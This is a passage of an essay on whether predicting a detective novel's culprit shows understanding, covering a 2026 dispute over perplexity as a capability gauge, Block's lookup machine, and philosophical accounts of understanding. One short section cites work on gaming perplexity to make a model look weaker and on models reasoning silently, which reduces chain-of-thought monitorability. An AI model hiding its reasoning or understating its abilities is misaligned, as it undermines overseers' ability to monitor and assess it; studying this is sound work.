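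To test the theory, the researchers trained small networks on an artificial mixture of tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task rather suddenly, starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was more tentative. As the models got larger, the loss fell abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others. Michaud and colleagues thought the gradual declines might happen when a prediction depends on several skills.

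In this theory, when a model learns to name the murderer depends on whether doing so is a separate skill. If it is, the model would learn it very late, because it is useful for only one token in a billion. If it is instead a combination of common skills, the model could do it fairly soon after learning them. The average loss would hardly change in either case, so nobody could tell from the loss curve when a model had started to solve mysteries.

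Memorisation makes it even less likely that mysteries alone will teach the skill. Gwern argues that networks learn to memorise before they learn general methods, and switch only when there is too much to memorise. The internet contains too many sums for a network to store, so learning to add eventually takes less room than memorising the answers.

Memorising the culprits takes little storage by comparison. A model that can already recognise the books needs only 25,850 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, to store which of six suspects is guilty in each of 10,000 novels. In practice, most novels may appear too rarely in the training data for a model to remember the culprit. Still, training on 10,000 mysteries does little to force a model to learn a general method, though the much larger supply of other texts that require inference might.

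### The 2026 dispute over perplexity

*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes the OpenAI team behind that model as saying that "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". Pachocki gave the idea its most public test on 22 November 2026, when he published the losses of OpenAI's base models. In *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), the Chinese outlet 字母榜 used Sutskever's detective novel example to explain his reasoning.

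OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for loss. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, one unit equals 1.44 bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but according to 字母榜, he admits he doesn't know what they will be.

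These figures support a general connection between loss and ability. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the models had not seen the test code in training. But the newer models also differed in other ways, including how much reinforcement learning they received, so loss may not account for all of their new abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

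Cotra and Denain, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated how fast the figures were changing. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the average loss falls by 0.000026 bits, the full value of the murderer's name in a novel, in about an hour. (Code and novels are different kinds of text, so this is only an indication of scale.)

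Lower loss doesn't seem to bring understanding at a constant rate. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models became much better at solving written mysteries, overtaking the student players at *Watson & Holmes*. Yet the log-perplexity of their base models fell by only 0.025 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

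However, the shape of the curve might be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. If the total loss on a passage is 1,000 bits, the loss per token is 1 bit when the passage is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.25 bits when it is divided into 800, although the prediction is equally good. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected a measurement problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

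Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is to using it as the basis for a safety limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 lists some of Anthropic's comparisons in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's index of general capability:

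| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, the score rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. So we can't use loss to rank finished models by ability. Sutskever's claim could still be true of base models with similar later training, which is roughly how Kaplan uses loss as a forecast.

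Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code, web pages and mixed training text. About half of the progress therefore happened without better prediction, although this may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

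A capable model can have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. A company could use a subtler version of this trick to make a model look weaker than it is.

Loss may be a better guide to what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning silently. A base model has to predict the murderer's name silently, so this finding fits Sutskever's example better than a general capability score does. It would also explain how GPT-5 could become so good at written mysteries with so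 little improvement in loss.

But OpenAI's figures are averages over code, so they can't show how well its models predict a murderer's name. If a base model predicted the culprits' names in new mysteries much better than its predecessor did, even before the detective's explanation, that would be direct evidence that some of the fall in loss came from better use of the story.

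## Ned Block's lookup machine: the right name without reasoning

Even if a base model named the culprit in every new mystery, it wouldn't logically follow that the model had reasoned about any of them. The best-known argument for this comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes an imaginary machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply.

Block was attacking an idea derived from Alan Turing, that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagines a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time. A team of programmers keeps the conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

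1. A person types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The person types another sentence.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

The machine can answer anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

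Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't conclude that machines can't be intelligent, or that they would have to think as people do. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, disputes even his modest conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process.

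### A table of novels and culprits

A similar machine could name murderers. Its table has one row for every existing mystery, containing the text up to the reveal and the culprit's name. The machine finds the row that matches the book and gives the name a probability of almost 100%. Its loss on the name is therefore close to zero, although it reaches the name without comparing clock times or considering motives. A person who had memorised a list of mysteries and their murderers could do the same without having read any detective stories.

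This table would fail on any new novel. Block's argument therefore needs a much larger one, with a row for every text that could come before a reveal, including all the novels nobody has written. The larger table would contain all four versions of the Easter egg puzzle, each with the right child, so it would pass the test of changing one clue and any other test based only on the answers.

Somebody would have to fill in the rows. They could copy the name from the last chapter of an existing novel, but for an unwritten one they would have to read the clues and judge how likely each suspect was. A person would therefore do that reasoning before the machine was switched on. Block adds that the machine would be no more intelligent if its contents had come about by a cosmic accident, because it would still only be searching a list.

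The table shows that a system can name the culprit correctly without understanding the novel. Sutskever's bolder remark, that nobody can guess the detective's words without going deep into the book's meaning, therefore isn't true by logic alone. If it is true, that is because real systems can't work like the table.

### Why the table would be too big

Block himself discusses the objection that the machine would be too big to build. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, the machine must store about 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine that stored novels would need even more entries, because a total surprisal of 300,000 bits per novel corresponds to roughly 10^90,000 plausible novels.

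Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly, but a weaker one to Sutskever, whose claim is about networks that engineers can build and train.

Suppose a mystery comes down to 20 yes-or-no clues, such as whether the window was latched and whether the butler telephoned. The clues can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 patterns. A system that has memorised 10,000 novels, all with different patterns, has the answer for 0.95% of them. If it is given a random pattern and picks one of six suspects at random when it has no match, it will be right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing alone. Each additional clue halves the share of patterns it has memorised.

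The culprits for all 1,048,576 patterns would fit into about 340 kilobytes, but nobody has written a million mysteries for the system to learn from. (With about 270 clues, storage would be impossible too, since there would be more patterns than atoms in the observable universe.) A system that reliably names the culprit for new patterns must therefore be using something the new mysteries share with the old ones.

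Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expresses the difference between memorising and finding a regularity as a comparison of lengths:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the length of a rule, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Listing which of six suspects is guilty in 10,000 novels takes 25,850 bits. If a 2,000-bit rule assigns 90% probability to one suspect in each novel and is right 90% of the time, listing the culprits with its help takes about 7,010 more bits. The total is then about 9,010 bits instead of 25,850. A lookup table saves nothing, because it needs another row for every novel.

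Some sceptics think of language models as rough approximations of Block's machine, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The comparison is part of a long-running dispute over whether neural networks can serve as models of the mind, which Millière and Buckner (2024) trace in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. In their later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they reject the claim that language models are literally lookup machines. Models memorise some of their training text, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that wasn't in the training data.

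Block also has another answer to the objection about size. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly *without an astronomically large search* has put a condition on what happens inside the machine, and so has conceded his main point that the process matters.

Instead of requiring an exact match, a system could find the stored novel most like the new one and accuse the character who plays the same part as that novel's culprit. If all the patterns are equally likely, the closest of 10,000 stored novels differs from the new one in two clues or fewer about 87% of the time. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who suspects that models mostly do something like this, by interpolating between familiar examples. This method would often work, but a mystery writer can make the solution depend on a clue that differs.

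### A tally of clues

A compact system must use some structure in the clues, but that structure can be very simple. A tally could add a point for each incriminating fact about a suspect, subtract a point for each alibi, and accuse whoever has the most points. It applies to all 1,048,576 patterns without memorising any of them. The means, motive and opportunity checklist that Sprague and colleagues tried was a tally of this sort, and it did about as well as GPT-4 reasoning about the whole story. So success on new mysteries can rule out a lookup table without showing that the system understands much of the plot.

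A tally can even be the best possible method. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a suspect by a fixed factor for each clue, and multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A tally with the right weights therefore uses all the information in the clues. The tally goes wrong when the weight of one clue depends on another, which mystery writers arrange deliberately.

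*Ackroyd* does this repeatedly. In a tally, Sheppard loses a point for his alibi at half past nine. Once the reader thinks of the dictaphone, the alibi is worthless, and the effort that went into faking it counts against anyone who could have set up the machine. The value of what Sheppard and Parker say about the telephone call depends on which of them is lying. The prints from Paton's shoes count against him until the reader realizes that somebody else could have worn them, and then they suggest that somebody is framing him.

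Better weights can't solve this problem. Suppose a witness knows whether the doctor was in the study, and whoever was in the study is the murderer:

| | The witness is honest | The witness is lying |
|---|---|---|
| "He was in the study" | Guilty | Innocent |
| "He was somewhere else" | Innocent | Guilty |

Suppose the tally adds *a* points if the witness puts the doctor in the study and *b* points if the witness is lying, and its verdict is guilty if the total is more than *t*. When an honest witness puts the doctor elsewhere, the total is zero and the doctor is innocent, so *t* can't be below zero. The doctor is guilty if an honest witness puts him in the study or a liar puts him elsewhere, so *a* and *b* must each be more than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also more than *t*, so the tally wrongly gives a guilty verdict when a liar puts him in the study. A tally can therefore get at most three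 of the four cases right.

A tally could therefore do well on a benchmark. If a fifth of the mysteries had a twist, and the tally solved none of those but 90% of the rest, it would score 72%. To detect it, researchers would have to report the score on mysteries with a twist separately.

An engineer could add a special rule to the tally for each pair of clues that affect each other. But twenty clues form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a rule for every possible combination would recreate the million-row table. A compact system that handles faked alibis and liars in general, including in new arrangements, probably needs to represent who was where, who knew what and who had a reason to lie. The argument from size is therefore much stronger for such plots than for mysteries that a tally can solve.

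Real networks may fall somewhere in between. Millière and Buckner discuss a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal state mirrored the board, and when the researchers changed its record of one square, its next move suited the altered board. The network appeared to have a proper model of the game, though later studies suggested that it combined many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than using one consistent method. A model could solve mysteries in the same way, using many small rules that together work for most plots but occasionally fail on one that a person would find easy.

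### Competence, process and reasons

Sutskever called understanding a nebulous concept. Philosophers have more definite accounts of it, and they disagree about whether a system understands if it can solve mysteries it has never seen.

On the simplest functional view, understanding is competence. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) attributes versions of this view to the philosophers Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus. If a system reliably names the culprit in new mysteries, copes with characters who lie and changes its answer when the decisive clue changes, then it understands the mysteries, because that is all understanding requires. The drawback is that the complete table of possible novels would understand them too, which is an odd thing to believe about a list. A defender can dismiss this objection because nobody could build the table.

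Queloz and Beckmann prefer to say that understanding is the internal model underlying the competence, a model of how the things in some domain depend on one another. They argue that people need the concept of understanding because they can't watch a doctor or a pilot deal with every possible situation. People instead look for signs that the competence will carry over to new situations, such as a clear explanation or a good answer to a "what if" question.

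They discuss Sutskever's detective story and agree that guessing "the butler" isn't good enough. But they deny that compressing data well is the same as understanding it. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but that would have relied on patterns in the writing and taught the stenographer nothing about planets. A model that lowers its loss by learning which words Christie overuses is like the stenographer, while one that works out what happened in Ackroyd's study is more like Kepler.

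This account avoids the all-or-nothing choice that Block's example encourages, because understanding can be more or less deep.

A tally understands a little, since it reflects the fact that alibis count in a suspect's favour. A model that assigned Sheppard a 90% probability but couldn't explain why would have what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

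Freeborn similarly holds that a system understands something if it contains a model that tracks real regularities and uses that model to make its predictions. He argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fragmented and not unified by a few general principles. He leaves language models to be treated separately, because we must first ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

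Beckmann and Queloz apply their ideas to language models and distinguish three levels of understanding. In *Ackroyd*, the first would be to recognise that "the doctor", "Sheppard" and the narrator's "I" are the same man. The second would be to keep track of facts such as who has the dictaphone. The third would be to grasp a principle that connects many facts, such as that an alibi is only as reliable as the estimated time of death. They think studies of models' internals provide some evidence for all three, but stress that cruder methods operate alongside them. The same model might therefore understand one mystery but use a shortcut to name the right culprit in the next.

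Other philosophers set a higher standard for reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that to reason to a conclusion, a person must take the premises to support it. Poirot does this when he treats the ten-minute walk as a reason to suspect Sheppard. If a language model has no beliefs, it can't do this, even when it names the right murderer. Millière and Buckner point out that many philosophers find this standard too demanding, because it seems to exclude unconscious reasoning and reasoning by animals.

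On a less demanding account, reasoning requires a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject matter. A system would have to apply "nobody can be in two places at once" to a butler as readily as to a doctor. People don't always do this, since they accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Language models show the same bias.

If the model explained its answer well, that wouldn't prove it understood the novel, and it would be weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from a person. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning.

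### Meaning and the world of the story

Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, no matter how much text it gets or how well it predicts. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. Intentions concern something outside language, so the training text doesn't include them.

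They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how one islander replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It can handle small talk, but because it has never connected words like "coconut" with the things they refer to, it can't help when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts or asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

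On this view, a base model trained only on text doesn't understand a mystery even if it always names the murderer. Bender and Koller similarly accept that if systems trained only on text learned to translate accurately, that would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent, but it means that no score on any set of mysteries could be evidence against it.

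Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will eventually give itself away. When they gave GPT-2 the bear question in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could answer that developers now train many models on images and human feedback too, and that their argument doesn't cover models trained this way.

Millière and Buckner describe two philosophical replies. One is that words refer to things through a chain of use that leads back to the people who first named them. A model that learned "dagger" from human writers may inherit the connection, just as people can talk about places they have never seen. The other is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, although no such machine exists. It remains disputed whether learning to predict text is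 enough for a model to acquire those relations or only lets it imitate them.

The second reply suits detective stories well, because Dr. Sheppard is fictional and nobody can point at him either. Bender and Koller acknowledge that people can communicate about a hypothetical world that exists only in the speaker's mind. Everything a human reader knows about the murder at Fernly Park comes from Christie's text, which the model also has. The human reader also knows what a dagger feels like and how long five minutes feels on a cold night. That experience may be essential to understanding the words fully, but someone who had never taken a walk could still see that ten minutes is too long for a five-minute walk.

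A successful solver, then, understands the world of the story, which can differ from the real one. In Conan Doyle's "The Speckled Band", the murderer has trained a snake to climb down a bell-rope and come back when he whistles. Real snakes can't be trained to do this, so a reader who knew a lot about snakes might rule out the correct solution.
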